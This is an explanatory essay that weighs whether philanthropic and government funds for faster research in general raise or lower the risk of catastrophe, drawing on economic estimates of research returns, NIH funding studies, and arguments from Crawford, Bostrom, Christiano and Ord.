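# Does Funding Faster Research Reduce or Increase Catastrophic Risk?

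## What a progress fund does, and what it would mean for it to reduce risk

A progress fund is a grantmaking programme that aims to speed up research in general rather than in one chosen field. Both philanthropists and governments run such programmes. Their funders expect better medicine and higher incomes. Critics point out that faster research may also bring forward discoveries that could kill a great many people. The two sides disagree about whether such a fund makes a catastrophe more or less likely, and whether any increase in risk is worth accepting.

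Suppose a philanthropist pays a government science agency to run randomised trials of the way it picks projects. The agency randomly assigns applications to either its usual panel or a different procedure, follows up what each set of projects produced, and adopts the procedure that did better. Matt Clancy, an economist who led the innovation policy programme at the large US grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gave made-up numbers for a case like this in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. If science moves 10% faster, then after ten years it is about a year ahead of where it would have been. Treatments due in year ten arrive in year nine, but so does everything else due in year ten. In Clancy's example, that includes a cheap genetic engineering technology that anyone could use with parts ordered online, and that a malicious user could use to make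 pandemics.

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), Clancy adds that the order in which weapons and defences arrive matters. Advanced AI might eventually supply a defence against such weapons, and companies develop it mostly outside the academic laboratories that the grant speeds up. Suppose the defence would arrive in year ten with or without the grant, and the weapon would also arrive in year ten without it. If the grant brings the weapon forward to year nine, there is a year with the weapon and no defence.

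### What the money buys

Much of the money goes to metascience, the study of how institutions fund, organise and carry out research, and what makes research more productive. The Federation of American Scientists' *What the Metascience Community Should Learn From the Federal Evidence Movement* lists the field's subjects as grant awards, peer review, the organisation of laboratories and the make-up of research portfolios.

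Trials of grant review already happen. The Research on Research Institute, whose *Seize the Meta-Moment* (2026) maps metascience in 18 countries, has also reported a comparison between the traditional panel and distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. The two procedures would have funded mostly different projects, so the choice of procedure has a large effect on who gets the money. That difference doesn't show which procedure picks better science, and a fund would need to know this before claiming to have sped up science.

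Other grants pay for checking whether published results hold up. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies much of Open Philanthropy's money, lists a December 2024 grant of $1,005,774 in *Showing grants tagged "Innovation Policy"*. It went to the Institute for Replication, which repeats published studies. The hope is that fewer researchers will then waste years building on false findings.

New kinds of research institute cost more. Convergent Research describes a focused research organisation as a nonprofit run like a startup that works on one well-defined bottleneck for a fixed period and often gives away the resulting tools or data. Convergent has launched ten in the United States and two more in Britain with ARIA, a government agency for high-risk research. Of the British two, Meridial has an initial £14 million to build a microscope platform that tracks connections between nerve cells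 in living animals, and Echo Labs has £7 million to make ecosystems easier to measure and forecast. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has announced a much larger sum, $1.5 billion over a decade, for X-Labs, which are independent teams that work outside universities and other traditional institutions.

Progress funds also make grants for people and for policy. Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 for a course that trains the leaders of large coordinated research programmes. It also gave $9,341,660 over three years to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that works on metascience and high-skill immigration, among other things. The institute influences how public money is spent. In 2023 it became a partner of the NSF, and according to Heterodox STEM's *The Institute for Progress and Science Funding*, it designs experiments on how the agency receives, reviews and funds proposals.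 Open Philanthropy has since moved its innovation work into a larger fund, which Berger and Reid (2025) introduced in *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund*.

The staff of a fund for malaria or pandemic preparedness can choose projects by what each will probably discover or prevent. Clancy told 80,000 Hours that Open Philanthropy's biosecurity and AI programmes do make such choices, and turn down research that looks harmful. A progress fund mostly can't select projects this way. Clancy gives the example of immigration law, where a visa rule can admit people with certain qualifications but can't realistically admit only those whose future projects will turn out to be safe. Better grant review likewise helps both an agency's vaccine researchers and its virologists.

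In practice, the line between general and targeted funding is not always clear. Meridial's microscope belongs to one field, but ARIA is also backing a type of organisation. Coefficient Giving's *Innovation Policy* page includes both reforms that speed up science across the board and work to identify and minimise risks from new capabilities. A fund can therefore combine targeted protection with general acceleration, and the dispute is about the general acceleration.

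### Catastrophe, hazard and speed

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed one person in a hundred would be among the worst events in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe, because the survivors could recover.

The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per year, given that none has happened yet. Small hazards accumulate. If the rate is 0.1% a year for a century, the chance of getting through all hundred years is 0.999 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 90.5%, which leaves a 9.5% chance of catastrophe. With hazard rates h₁, h₂ and so on up to year T, the total probability is

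P = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T).

A fund reduces risk on net if it lowers P over the whole period that matters, even if it makes some years more dangerous. Suppose it doubles the hazard rate in the example to 0.2% for the first ten years, then lowers it to 0.05%, half the original rate, for the other ninety. P falls from 9.5% to about 6.3%. An argument that a fund raises the danger in the near term, or that it makes the distant future safer, is therefore incomplete without an account of the rest of the period.

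Dual-use research is research whose results can be used both to protect and to harm. Research on how a virus passes between hosts, for example, can help both a vaccine designer and someone who wants a virus to spread. A safety mechanism is anything that lowers the harm from a dangerous technology, such as a vaccine, law, treaty, norm, or monitoring system. Some of these come from laboratories, and faster research should deliver them sooner. It is much less clear that better peer review speeds up the ones that diplomats and legislators produce.

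"Speeding up research" can also mean two things. A one-off advance makes every later discovery arrive earlier by the same amount of time. A lasting speed-up permanently raises the rate of progress, so the later a discovery would have arrived, the more time it gains. Suppose three discoveries would otherwise arrive at the start of 2040, 2060 and 2100, and the fund takes effect at the start of 2030.

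| Without the fund | One-off advance of one year | Lasting speed-up of 10% from 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2040 | 2039 | early 2039 |
| 2060 | 2059 | spring 2057 |
| 2100 | 2099 | late summer 2093 |

The last column comes from dividing each wait by 1.1, so a discovery 70 years off at the old pace arrives after about 63.6 years. The two kinds of acceleration give nearly the same date for the 2040 discovery, but their dates for the one due in 2100 are more than five years apart.

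The same grant could produce either a fixed lead or a growing one. If the trials of grant review raise the pace of research by 10%, and agencies would have found the same improvement ten years later, the lead grows to about one year and then stops. Everything after that arrives about a year early. If nobody else would ever have found the improvement, the lead keeps growing. The outcome depends on what others would have done without the fund, which is hard to observe.

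### Three questions that often get run together

People who argue about whether a progress fund is "good" or "safe" may have any of these in mind:

- Does the fund lower the total probability of catastrophe, so that it is net risk-reducing?
- Does it raise expected welfare once gains in health and income count too, so that it is net beneficial?
- Is it the best use of the money?

If, for example, the chance of an existential catastrophe this century were 10% without the fund and 10.01% with it, the fund would increase existential risk overall, whatever else it achieved.

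We can measure welfare in years of life for everybody alive, at today's standard of living. Suppose the fund's contribution to medicine and growth is worth 0.05 of such a year, or about eighteen days per person, and a catastrophe would destroy 200 such years. The added risk reduces expected welfare by 0.0001 × 200 = 0.02 of a year. The fund therefore has a net benefit of 0.03 of a year, even though it makes catastrophe more likely.

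That verdict depends heavily on the assumption that a catastrophe would destroy the equivalent of 200 years. At 500 years, the same fund's gain and expected loss cancel. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would destroy the equivalent of 10,000 years should oppose the fund, because the expected loss would be one year and the gain only eighteen days.

Even if a catastrophe means losing 200 years, the money might do more good elsewhere. Suppose that spending the same sum on detecting new pathogens early would bring only 0.01 of a year in ordinary health gains but would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9.98%. The lower risk would be worth 0.02% of 200 years, or 0.04 of a year. The total would be 0.05 of a year, compared with 0.03 for the progress fund, so a donor could accept every argument for the fund and still give the money to the detection programme.

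Much of the public disagreement looks less stark when these questions are separated. A defender who cites two centuries of rising life expectancy is talking about welfare, while a critic who cites engineered pandemics is usually talking about the probability of catastrophe, so both can be right. Funders have not always claimed to lower risk. Open Philanthropy described its innovation programme as seeking growth "without unduly increasing risks from emerging technologies", which allows for some increase.

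If faster science turned out to be harmful, a philanthropist's realistic alternative to a progress fund would be another grant, and no one would be obliged to slow science down. When 80,000 Hours asked what Open Philanthropy would have done with such a finding, Clancy ruled out paying to thwart science. The money could go to something unrelated, such as farm animal welfare, or to work on choosing more wisely which science to pursue.

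### Where the two concerns came from

The case for funding progress itself took its current form in July 2019, when Patrick Collison, of the payments company Stripe, and Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, published *We Need a New Science of Progress* in *The Atlantic*. By progress they meant the combined economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organisational advance that has raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. They complained that research on its causes was scattered across many disciplines, and proposed a field called Progress Studies to bring it together. Science funding was one of their main examples. According to figures they took from the National Institutes of Health, the agency gave 12 times more money to scientists under 40 than to those over 50 in 1980, but by 2019 scientists aged 50 or older were getting five times more. They thought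 hardly anyone was trying to find out whether this was an improvement. They called the field "closer to medicine than biology" because they wanted its researchers to act on their findings.

Some academics disputed the novelty of Collison and Cowen's article. Coyle (2019) described righteous indignation among scholars who felt that they had overlooked a vast existing literature. Cowen answered such critics in a post on his blog, Marginal Revolution, titled *We need a new science of progress* (2019), pointing out that the article discusses antecedents in at least nine paragraphs. The article did not discuss dangerous discoveries, and it seems few economists would have expected it to. Clancy told 80,000 Hours that his field, the economics of innovation, more or less takes it as given that scientific progress is good, and that he had found it frustrating when other people did not.

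The worry about dangerous technology, and about the order in which technologies arrive, is much older. Clancy traces it to "Can We Survive Technology?", a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked under wartime secrecy. Von Neumann thought that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together "that it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He thought secrecy could hold a technique back for perhaps five years, and he expected humanity to muddle through. Clancy draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same passage, which is that if a transformative technology may be close, a few years in which protective research runs ahead of dangerous research could be worth having. This approach was later called differential development.

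### What the answer turns on

The grants first have to speed research up by more than would have happened anyway. Adoption of trial findings is far from automatic. Times Higher Education's *Scholars ‘not yet convinced by metascience movement’* reports that metascience researchers in Australia have met grant reviewers who were "actively hostile", and that decision-makers in Germany often acknowledge the evidence and then use it selectively. If nobody adopts a trial's findings, the trial has almost no effect on catastrophic risk.

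A fund can also bring the danger forward only if the danger depends on the research it accelerates. Clancy takes seriously the possibility that scientists have already made the discoveries behind the next generation of biological weapons, and that only more general technology, most likely AI, is missing. In that case, faster academic biology would bring cures sooner without much changing when the danger arrives.

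The effect on risk also depends on how the danger ends. If research ends it, by producing good enough vaccines and detection, then faster research makes the danger both start and end sooner. If it ends because of something the faster research doesn't speed up, such as a treaty or a technology that other people are building, then starting sooner means people are exposed for longer. Safety mechanisms may also need time to form, however quickly laboratories work.

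Weighing the risks of faster research against its benefits also requires value judgments. How bad a catastrophe would be depends on what the long-run future is worth, and the benefits of faster research depend on whether reaching the same future a little earlier has lasting or only temporary value.

Collison and Cowen hoped that people who understood progress could produce more of it. It is a separate claim that the same understanding would let a funder choose the direction of progress, and von Neumann's essay is an early argument that it would not, or would for only a few years.

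## The case for funding research in general

The case for a progress fund is mostly economic. Its supporters argue that:

- research returns far more to society than it costs;
- companies and cautious public funders pay for too little of it;
- extra money leads to extra research, instead of replacing money that somebody else would have spent;
- a small fund can improve the way much larger budgets work.

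All of this could be true of a fund that makes a catastrophe more likely. Some supporters therefore also argue that safety comes from progress.

### What a dollar of research returns

Much of the value of research goes to people who didn't pay for it. Customers get a better product, rivals copy it, and later inventors build on it. These spillovers, as economists call them, are hard to add up. Economists who try to do so for a single invention tend to choose one that worked, which makes research look more valuable than it is.

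Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, avoid this problem by looking at the whole economy. They imagine that a country stops all research for one year and then resumes the same projects. This pause is the reverse of a one-off advance. It saves the country a year's research budget, but every later improvement arrives a year late, so the country is poorer by one year's growth in each year that follows.

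Let g be the growth rate of income per person, r the discount rate (how much less a dollar is worth for each year we wait for it), x research spending per person and y income per person. The country saves x/y of a year's income. It loses a fraction g of its income every year for ever, and a permanent loss of that size has a present value of g/r. The ratio of benefit to cost is

ρ = (g/r) / (x/y).

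In the United States, income per person has grown by about 1.8% a year over the long run, and research and development has taken about 2.7% of GDP. At a discount rate of 5%, a year's growth is worth 0.018/0.05 = 0.36, or 36% of one year's income. Dividing by 0.027 gives 13.3, so the average dollar of research returns about $13. The return rises to $66.70 at a discount rate of 1% and falls to $6.70 at 10%.

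The formula wrongly assumes both that formal research causes all growth in income per person and that it pays off immediately. Official income figures also leave out some of the benefits. Jones and Summers make a series of corrections, applying each one separately to the $13.30 baseline.

| Change to the calculation | Return per $1 |
| --- | --- |
| None | $13.30 |
| Research pays off after 10 years | $8.10 |
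| Research pays off after 20 years | $4.90 |
| Net private investment counts as a cost of using new ideas | $5.30 |
| All investment that raises capital per worker counts as a cost | $4.00 |
| Official figures understate growth by 0.65 points a year | $18.10 |
| Longer lives count as a benefit | $15.80 to $31.90 |
| Figures for all OECD countries replace the US ones | $31.80 |

Jones and Summers correct for investment because a new chip design is worth nothing until somebody builds the chips. If half of all productivity growth came without research spending, for example from workers getting better at their jobs, the $4 return would fall to $2, still twice the cost. They cautiously estimate a return of about $5 per dollar, and think that reasonable allowances for health or mismeasured growth could raise it to $10 or $20. I put little weight on the exact figure, but it is hard to choose assumptions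 under which research loses money on average.

A fund needs to know the return on its next dollar, though, which could be well below the average if existing funders already pick the best projects. Jones and Summers give some reasons to think the gap is small. Studies that compare firms and industries with different research budgets also find high returns to extra spending. It is also very hard to tell in advance which projects will succeed. At one prominent venture capital firm, the partners' first scores for start-ups were almost useless for predicting how those start-ups later did. If funders can't predict success, the projects that just miss out should be about as good as those that get funded.

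This argument is awkward for a progress fund that pays for trials of grant review. If nobody can tell good proposals from bad ones, extra projects will be nearly as good as existing ones, but better ways of choosing projects won't achieve much either. The fund has to believe that there is some skill in choosing, in which case the next dollar probably buys somewhat worse research than the average dollar. Cutting paperwork or building shared tools doesn't have this problem.

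The formula has no term for catastrophe. Past GDP reflects any damage technology has already done to output, but not a disaster that hasn't happened. Discounting makes this omission look smaller than it is, because at 5% a year a dollar lost a century from now counts for less than one cent today.

The formula's permanent 1.8% gain in income has the same expected value as removing an immediate 1.8% chance of losing all income forever. A country that cared only about expected income would therefore fund another year of research even if that year carried a 1% chance of killing everyone. Almost nobody would accept that risk, because the people would be lost as well as their income. The high return on research is good evidence that research is valuable if we survive it, but it provides little evidence about whether we will.

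### Why companies and governments might pay for too little

A company pays for research when it expects to profit, so the gains to other people don't affect its decision. Basic research, which has no particular application in view, is the hardest kind to profit from. General relativity is essential for satellite navigation, which ride-hailing companies now depend on, but an investor in Einstein's day had no way to profit from that use. Basic research accounts for about 17% of recent US research spending, according to figures that Jones and Summers use, compared with 63% for the development of specific products.

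Companies can also do too much research, by spending heavily to take customers from a rival or by duplicating each other's work. The whole-economy method already accounts for this, because GDP rises only when the country as a whole produces more. The return is still high, so the claim that society pays for too little research looks well supported, at least for research that isn't dangerous.

The same argument applies to the harm research can do. A company whose published method makes it easier to build a pathogen doesn't have to pay for the extra risk, just as it isn't paid when others put its ideas to good use. Without intervention, companies will do too little useful research and take too little care. A general research subsidy helps with the first problem but can make the second worse.

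Governments fund research partly because companies don't fund enough of it. Berger and Reid, announcing Open Philanthropy's Abundance and Growth Fund, argue that governments do this badly. They say the NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) burden scientists with paperwork and slow reviews, and prefer incremental projects to ones that are more likely to fail but might transform a field.

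That diagnosis comes from people who fund reform, so it deserves some caution, but there is older evidence that scientists were unhappy with the NIH's procedures. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, quote a report that the agency commissioned in 2000. Researchers interviewed for it complained that the NIH sent too much of the best science to too few review committees, where it competed with itself, while committees covering less important work enjoyed undeserved "entitlements". These were perceptions, and the report is a quarter of a century old, but the rule behind the complaint proved useful for measuring the effects of grants.

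### Whether a grant adds research

A grant's additionality is the research that would have happened later or not at all without it. This is difficult to measure because funders favor research that already looks promising. If the NIH spends more on some kind of cancer research and drug companies then file more patents in that area, the grants may have caused the patents. But the NIH and the companies may both have seen that a breakthrough was close, in which case the companies would have filed the patents anyway.

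Azoulay and colleagues found some funding that was close to random. At the NIH, a committee of scientists scores applications on one scientific topic, such as cell signalling, regardless of disease. Separate institutes, each covering a disease area, then fund their applications in order of rank within their committees until the money runs out. Whether an application is funded therefore depends on both its own quality and the quality of the other applications its committee happened to review.

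Suppose two cancer applications go to different committees. One gets the better score but ranks ninth, because its committee also reviewed several excellent proposals on other diseases. The other gets a worse score but ranks eighth, because its competitors were weak. If the National Cancer Institute's money runs out after the applications ranked eighth, it funds the one with the worse score. Over many applications, this can give two research areas with equally good proposals different amounts of money.

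Azoulay and colleagues looked at the 25 applications on either side of each institute's cut-off. They compared areas with the same number and quality of applications in that range, and called the money an area received for those applications its windfall. The windfall averaged 5.6% of an area's funding for the year. They then looked at patents filed by drug and biotechnology companies from 1980 to 2012.

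One way to measure the effect is to count patents that cite papers by NIH grantees. These citations show that companies use the research, but a company might have paid for the same work if the NIH had not. So Azoulay and colleagues also counted all company patents in the same research area, regardless of who had funded the work. They identified the area by matching papers on their keywords. If public money only replaced private money, the total number of patents would stay the same when NIH funding rose.

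An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to 2.3 extra company patents, or about one for every two or three grants. Half of the patents resulting from NIH funding were for a different disease from the one the grant was meant to address. NBER's *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015) reported a higher estimate of 3.1 extra patents, from the first version of the paper.

I find this convincing evidence that NIH grants don't simply displace company research. It is weaker evidence of how much good the grants do, because a few patents are worth a great deal and most are worth little. We also can't tell from a patent count whether the extra research made a pandemic more or less likely.

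Extra public research money also partly raises scientists' pay, as the economist Austan Goolsbee found. It takes years to train a scientist, so when a government suddenly spends more, some of the money goes to higher pay for people who would have been doing research anyway. Suppose all research spending goes on pay, a government increases that spending by 10%, and pay rises by 3% as a result. The government then gets only about 6.8% more research (1.10/1.03 ≈ 1.068).

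The NIH windfalls were probably too small to affect scientists' pay nationwide, so the patent estimate may be too optimistic for a large national increase in spending. A fund can keep some of its money from going to higher salaries instead of more research by increasing the number of scientists, which is one reason progress funds care about visas for skilled immigrants.

### Leverage over larger budgets

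If the Abundance and Growth Fund spent its whole $120 million on ordinary NIH-style grants, and each $10 million led to 2.3 patents, the grants would lead to about 28 patents. Its donors hope for much more, which they expect to get by changing how governments and universities spend their own money.

The expected gain depends on the size of the budget, the size of the improvement, the chance of success and how long others would have taken to make the same change. Suppose a $5 million grant has a 10% chance of making an agency that spends $10 billion a year 1% more productive, five years before the agency would have made the change itself. A 1% improvement is worth $100 million a year, so the expected gain is 0.1 × $100 million × 5, or $50 million worth of research, which is ten times the cost of the grant. If the chance of success is only 1%, the grant does no better than paying for research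 directly.

Open Philanthropy scores grants against the benefit of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. At the time of the launch, it valued average scientific research at about 70 times that benefit, based on Clancy's estimate, while its bar for making a grant was about 2,100 times. A reform grant therefore had to do about 30 times as much good per dollar as funding average research. Berger agreed that this was a high bar and that people could reasonably doubt whether the grants cleared it, though he thought they sometimes did.

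Leverage also multiplies any harm. If a dollar of average research slightly raises the chance of catastrophe, a grant that causes thirty dollars' worth of extra research raises it by about thirty times as much. However skillfully the lobbying or trials are done, Open Philanthropy's calculation makes sense only if the benefits of average research outweigh the danger.

### The Abundance and Growth Fund

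Open Philanthropy launched the fund in March 2025 and committed to spend at least $120 million over three years. Good Ventures promised $60 million and other private donors matched it. The donors included Patrick Collison, who had called for a science of progress in 2019. Berger and Reid expected the fund to nearly triple Open Philanthropy's earlier commitments in these areas. They chose three years so they could see early results without committing for too long, since political conditions can change quickly.

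Their argument starts from the fact that many people can use an idea at once. A dose of penicillin treats one patient, but knowing how to make penicillin can help everybody. They cite an estimate by the economist Chad Jones that new ideas account for around half of the growth in US income per person over the past fifty years. They also cite an estimate by Benjamin Jones and Summers that each dollar spent on research returns $14.40.

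These two figures don't fit together well. The $14.40 is close to the uncorrected baseline of $13.30, which credits research with all growth in income per person. If ideas account for only half of that growth, the simplest adjustment halves the baseline to about $6.70, not far from the cautious estimate of $5. The case for the fund still holds, but the leverage is harder to achieve.

Research was also only part of the work the fund took over. Open Philanthropy had given over $20 million for innovation policy since 2021 and almost $27 million to campaigns for more housing since 2015. Berger and Reid's main examples of success are a New York zoning reform, which city planners expect to add 80,000 homes over 15 years, and the Institute for Progress's partnership with the NSF. Another grant went to the Market Shaping Accelerator at the University of Chicago, which designs ways to reward companies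 for inventions society needs, using vaccines as a model. The fund also planned to consider energy permits, clinical trial rules and limits on occupational licensing.

Cheaper housing may speed up innovation a little by letting more people move to cities where inventors work, but Open Philanthropy treated that as a small part of the benefit. Only part of the $120 million should therefore count as money for faster science. The early successes are also not evidence that science has sped up, since an agency can agree to test a new funding method long before anyone knows whether it works.

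Berger and Reid don't discuss catastrophic risk in the announcement, although Clancy, who ran the fund while Open Philanthropy looked for a permanent leader, had published his own assessment of the danger the year before. The announcement reached an online forum for people interested in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out, often with numbers, how to do the most good. One reader there objected that it was quite unclear whether boosting science and technology was good on balance, and wanted an effort to shift science towards safer technologies instead. Most of the other critics asked why the fund concentrated on such a rich country, and whether it was really as cost-effective as Open Philanthropy's other work.

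### Safety as a product of progress

In the fullest public argument between the two camps, Jason Crawford has debated members of the effective altruism movement who put existential risk first. Crawford founded The Roots of Progress, which promotes the study of progress and received early support from Open Philanthropy.

Both camps think the Industrial Revolution transformed human welfare and that most people underrate it. Crawford's side worries that progress is slowing and could stop. People who put existential risk first give more weight to the invention of nuclear weapons, and they expect engineered pandemics or advanced AI to be even more dangerous. They also tend to think technology will keep advancing whether or not philanthropists help.

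Crawford (2021), in *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies*, compared humanity to the passengers in a car. ("EA" is effective altruism and "XR" is existential risk.) Everyone agrees that the trip is worth making and that faster is better as long as the car doesn't crash. The people worried about existential risk want a better grip on the steering wheel before anyone accelerates. Crawford's side thinks the car is already slowing down, and considers regaining speed more important than better steering. He asked whether there was any sacrifice his opponents would refuse to make for a small reduction in risk. If faster progress could end poverty a century sooner, he argued, then failing to speed it up would be close to a global catastrophe.

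Most of the people who replied did not want to stop progress. Several said that they had better uses for the money. One pointed out that the world already spends about 2% of its income on research and development, while almost nobody works on reducing existential risk, so an extra dollar should go further there. Another said it was hard to tell even whether faster technology raises or lowers existential risk. Faster progress should eventually protect us from natural dangers, but that is a weak argument if those dangers were very unlikely to kill us all anyway.

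Crawford also thinks that stagnation is a serious danger in itself. In a 2024 exchange with Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, he said that most inventive periods in history were short and that we shouldn't assume ours will last. One person who had answered his earlier questions took the possibility of centuries of stagnation seriously but thought it much less likely than other existential risks. A temporary slowdown would be bad for living standards but wouldn't necessarily threaten humanity's future.

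Crawford makes his most direct argument about safety in his exchange with Collier, *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*, where he describes reducing risk as a crucial part of progress. His example is Underwriters Laboratories, whose engineers devised tests and standards for electrical parts, building materials and firefighting equipment in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Crawford credits this work with a dramatic fall in the number of fires. New technology had created new fire hazards, and making buildings safe took more technical work.

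He hopes that something similar will happen with disease. Far-UVC is a kind of ultraviolet light that kills germs, and Crawford thinks it could "basically eliminate respiratory disease". Collier replied that effective altruists also like far-UVC, but mainly as a defence against engineered pandemics, which could be much deadlier than natural ones. She once guessed that progress enthusiasts would want to fund a far-UVC study because coughs and colds make workers less productive, and Crawford tweeted exactly that about two days later.

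These examples make it very plausible that we need research to become safe, but they don't show that more research of every kind makes us safer. Underwriters Laboratories did well because its engineers worked on fire safety, and Crawford says that people underrate how much dedicated technical work safety takes. Both points are good reasons to fund safety work directly. To justify a progress fund on grounds of safety, he would also need to show that speeding up research in general brings forward enough protection to outweigh the new dangers it also brings forward.

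Engineers also had many fires to learn from. When a building burned down, investigators worked out why, and the next one could be built better. Trial and error may also work for smaller outbreaks and accidents, and their lessons could help prevent something worse. But nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe afterwards, so protection against one has to be ready before it happens.

In her main reply, Collier said she could see why people would choose more progress if the only choice were between more and less. But if we have some ability to steer progress, she said, it may be better to encourage vaccines for neglected tropical diseases than tools that help people make bioweapons. Crawford agreed that steering is possible, but objected that he hears far more people recommend it in general than work out what it would mean in a particular field.

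One reply to his 2021 questions argued that faster progress in energy, farming and most of medicine makes little difference to existential risk, so we can judge it mainly by how much it helps people now. Synthetic biology was different because each year of delay would give defenders more time to improve law enforcement and to learn to detect new pathogens by routine genetic sequencing. The reply's writer thought that known technology did not yet allow anyone to kill most of the world's population with a bioweapon, although secret state programmes might have come close. A fund that speeds up all of these fields together brings the benefits in energy, farming and medicine, but also leaves less time to prepare for such weapons.

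## Whether reaching the same future earlier has lasting value

Jones and Summers assume that a one-year advance makes people permanently richer. At a 5% discount rate, more than three quarters of the benefit's value comes from the first thirty years, so it hardly matters whether the gain is permanent. It matters much more to someone who cares about people in the distant future as much as people today. For them, the value of the advance depends on how much better the whole future becomes when everything in it happens a year sooner.

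### The cost of delay

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) argues that the energy lost by delaying space settlement is a reason to favour safety over speed, although it looks like an overwhelming argument for speed. His argument starts from the fact that stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy. An advanced civilisation could use that energy to support happy lives, so every year before people settle other star systems wastes a year of it.

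To estimate the loss, Bostrom takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, which has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10¹⁰ people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time, and each second of delay would mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. The figure would be much higher if computers could run human minds. He supposes that one star could power 10⁴² operations a second and that a brain needs about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ minds at once, and each second of delay would lose about 10²⁹ potential lives.

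But humanity would lose all of this if it died out, and would lose it for much longer. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people could realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades. Suppose the settled future would last L years, each as good as the last. A delay of d years loses d years' worth of value. Cutting the probability of existential catastrophe by p gains pL years' worth on average. The two are equal when

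d = pL.

If the future would last a billion years (L) and existential risk falls by one percentage point (p), the longest delay that the reduction would justify (d) is 10 million years. Bostrom uses this reasoning to conclude that a one-point cut in existential risk is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

The number of people alive in each year cancels out when we compare delay with extinction risk, so it doesn't matter whether each second of delay loses ten trillion lives or 10²⁹. Only the length of the delay relative to the length of the future matters. In a billion-year future, arriving one year earlier is worth as much as a one-in-a-billion cut in risk. Nobody could measure a change in risk that small, so we can't use this comparison to determine whether a progress fund does good. But if these assumptions are right, the fund's effect on our chance of survival, whether good or bad,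 will almost certainly matter more than reaching the same future earlier.

In the 2003 paper, "astronomical waste" means the value lost through delay. Later writers often use the term for the value that extinction would destroy, according to *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum.

### Progress that would have come anyway

The AI researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without relying on space settlement. In *On progress and prosperity*, Christiano (2014) responds to the common argument that progress has improved life and helped society cope with its problems, so we should expect more of it to do the same. He accepts this for people living in the next hundred years, and perhaps the next five hundred. He also thinks society greatly underrates how much economic and technological progress helps people, and says it pains him to argue the other side.

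Christiano's disagreement is about the long run. Better technology improves people's lives and helps them make the next improvement, but progress must eventually become extremely slow. At 2% growth a year, an economy would be about 10⁸⁶ times larger after 10,000 years, a multiple far greater than the number of atoms in our galaxy. Christiano expects our distant descendants to live in a "saturated" world, where nearly all the useful discoveries have already been made. Faster research now would bring that world sooner without making it any better.

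Christiano imagines replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. People living through the nineteenth century would gain enormously. After that, the same things would happen a hundred years earlier, and someone born long after progress had run its course would be no better off. A change in where civilisation ends up, such as whether it survives or which values it settles on, would last. Christiano therefore cares more about how quickly people solve problems relative to how quickly they create them. He thinks general progress speeds up both at almost the same rate.

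A reader of the post noticed a gap in this argument. If we could swap 2015 for 2016, humanity would get one fewer year of early twenty-first-century life and possibly one more year in the saturated world. That is an excellent trade if life in the saturated world is incredibly good. Whether humanity gets the extra year depends on what ends its history.

### Adding up the years

The philosopher Toby Ord has worked this out formally. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, writes v(t) for how well things are going for humanity at time t, on whatever view of value we hold, as long as we can add it up over time. If humanity's history ends at time T, the total value of the future is

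V = ∫₀ᵀ v(t) dt,

which is the area under the curve of v from now until the end. With one figure for each year, it is just the sum.

Suppose science, technology, institutions and morals all move ahead by a year. To keep the numbers small, say humanity has only five years left, and life improves from 10 units of value in the first year to 18 in the fifth. It would have reached 20 in a sixth.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
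| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No advance | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 70 |
| One-year advance, same end date | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 80 |
| One-year advance, end comes a year earlier | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | – | 60 |

If the end date stays the same, people skip a year worth 10 and get one worth 20, so the future is better by 10. If the end also comes a year earlier, they skip the year worth 10 and get nothing in return. For a small advance of δ years, the change in total value is approximately

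- (v(T) − v(0)) × δ if the end date stays the same;
- −v(0) × δ if the end comes earlier by δ as well.

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares the second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. You reach the best songs sooner but hear one fewer song.

In the bottom row of the table, people are better off by 2 units in each of the first four years, and the loss comes only in year five. A historian who studied the first four years would correctly conclude that faster progress had made life better. Ord therefore thinks that historical evidence, however rigorous, can't establish that an advance is good overall, because it shows only how progress has affected the quality of life so far, not whether progress will also bring forward the end.

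Progress doesn't change the date of some possible endings for humanity. The sun will burn out at the same time however advanced we are, and an asteroid or a supervolcano might also strike at a fixed time, provided we still can't stop it. The timing of other endings depends on what we have done. We might discover a technology that soon kills everyone, use up an essential resource, or be ruined by accumulated bureaucracy. If a fund brings a fatal discovery forward from 2100 to 2099, humanity loses a year. The fund has then done harm without increasing the total probability of catastrophe.

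Ord doesn't try to say which kind of ending is more likely, and he is explicit that he isn't calling progress bad. We can still work out how likely a fixed end date would have to be for an advance to be worthwhile. If its probability is q, the expected gain from a one-year advance is

q(v(T) − v(0)) − (1 − q)v(0) = q·v(T) − v(0).

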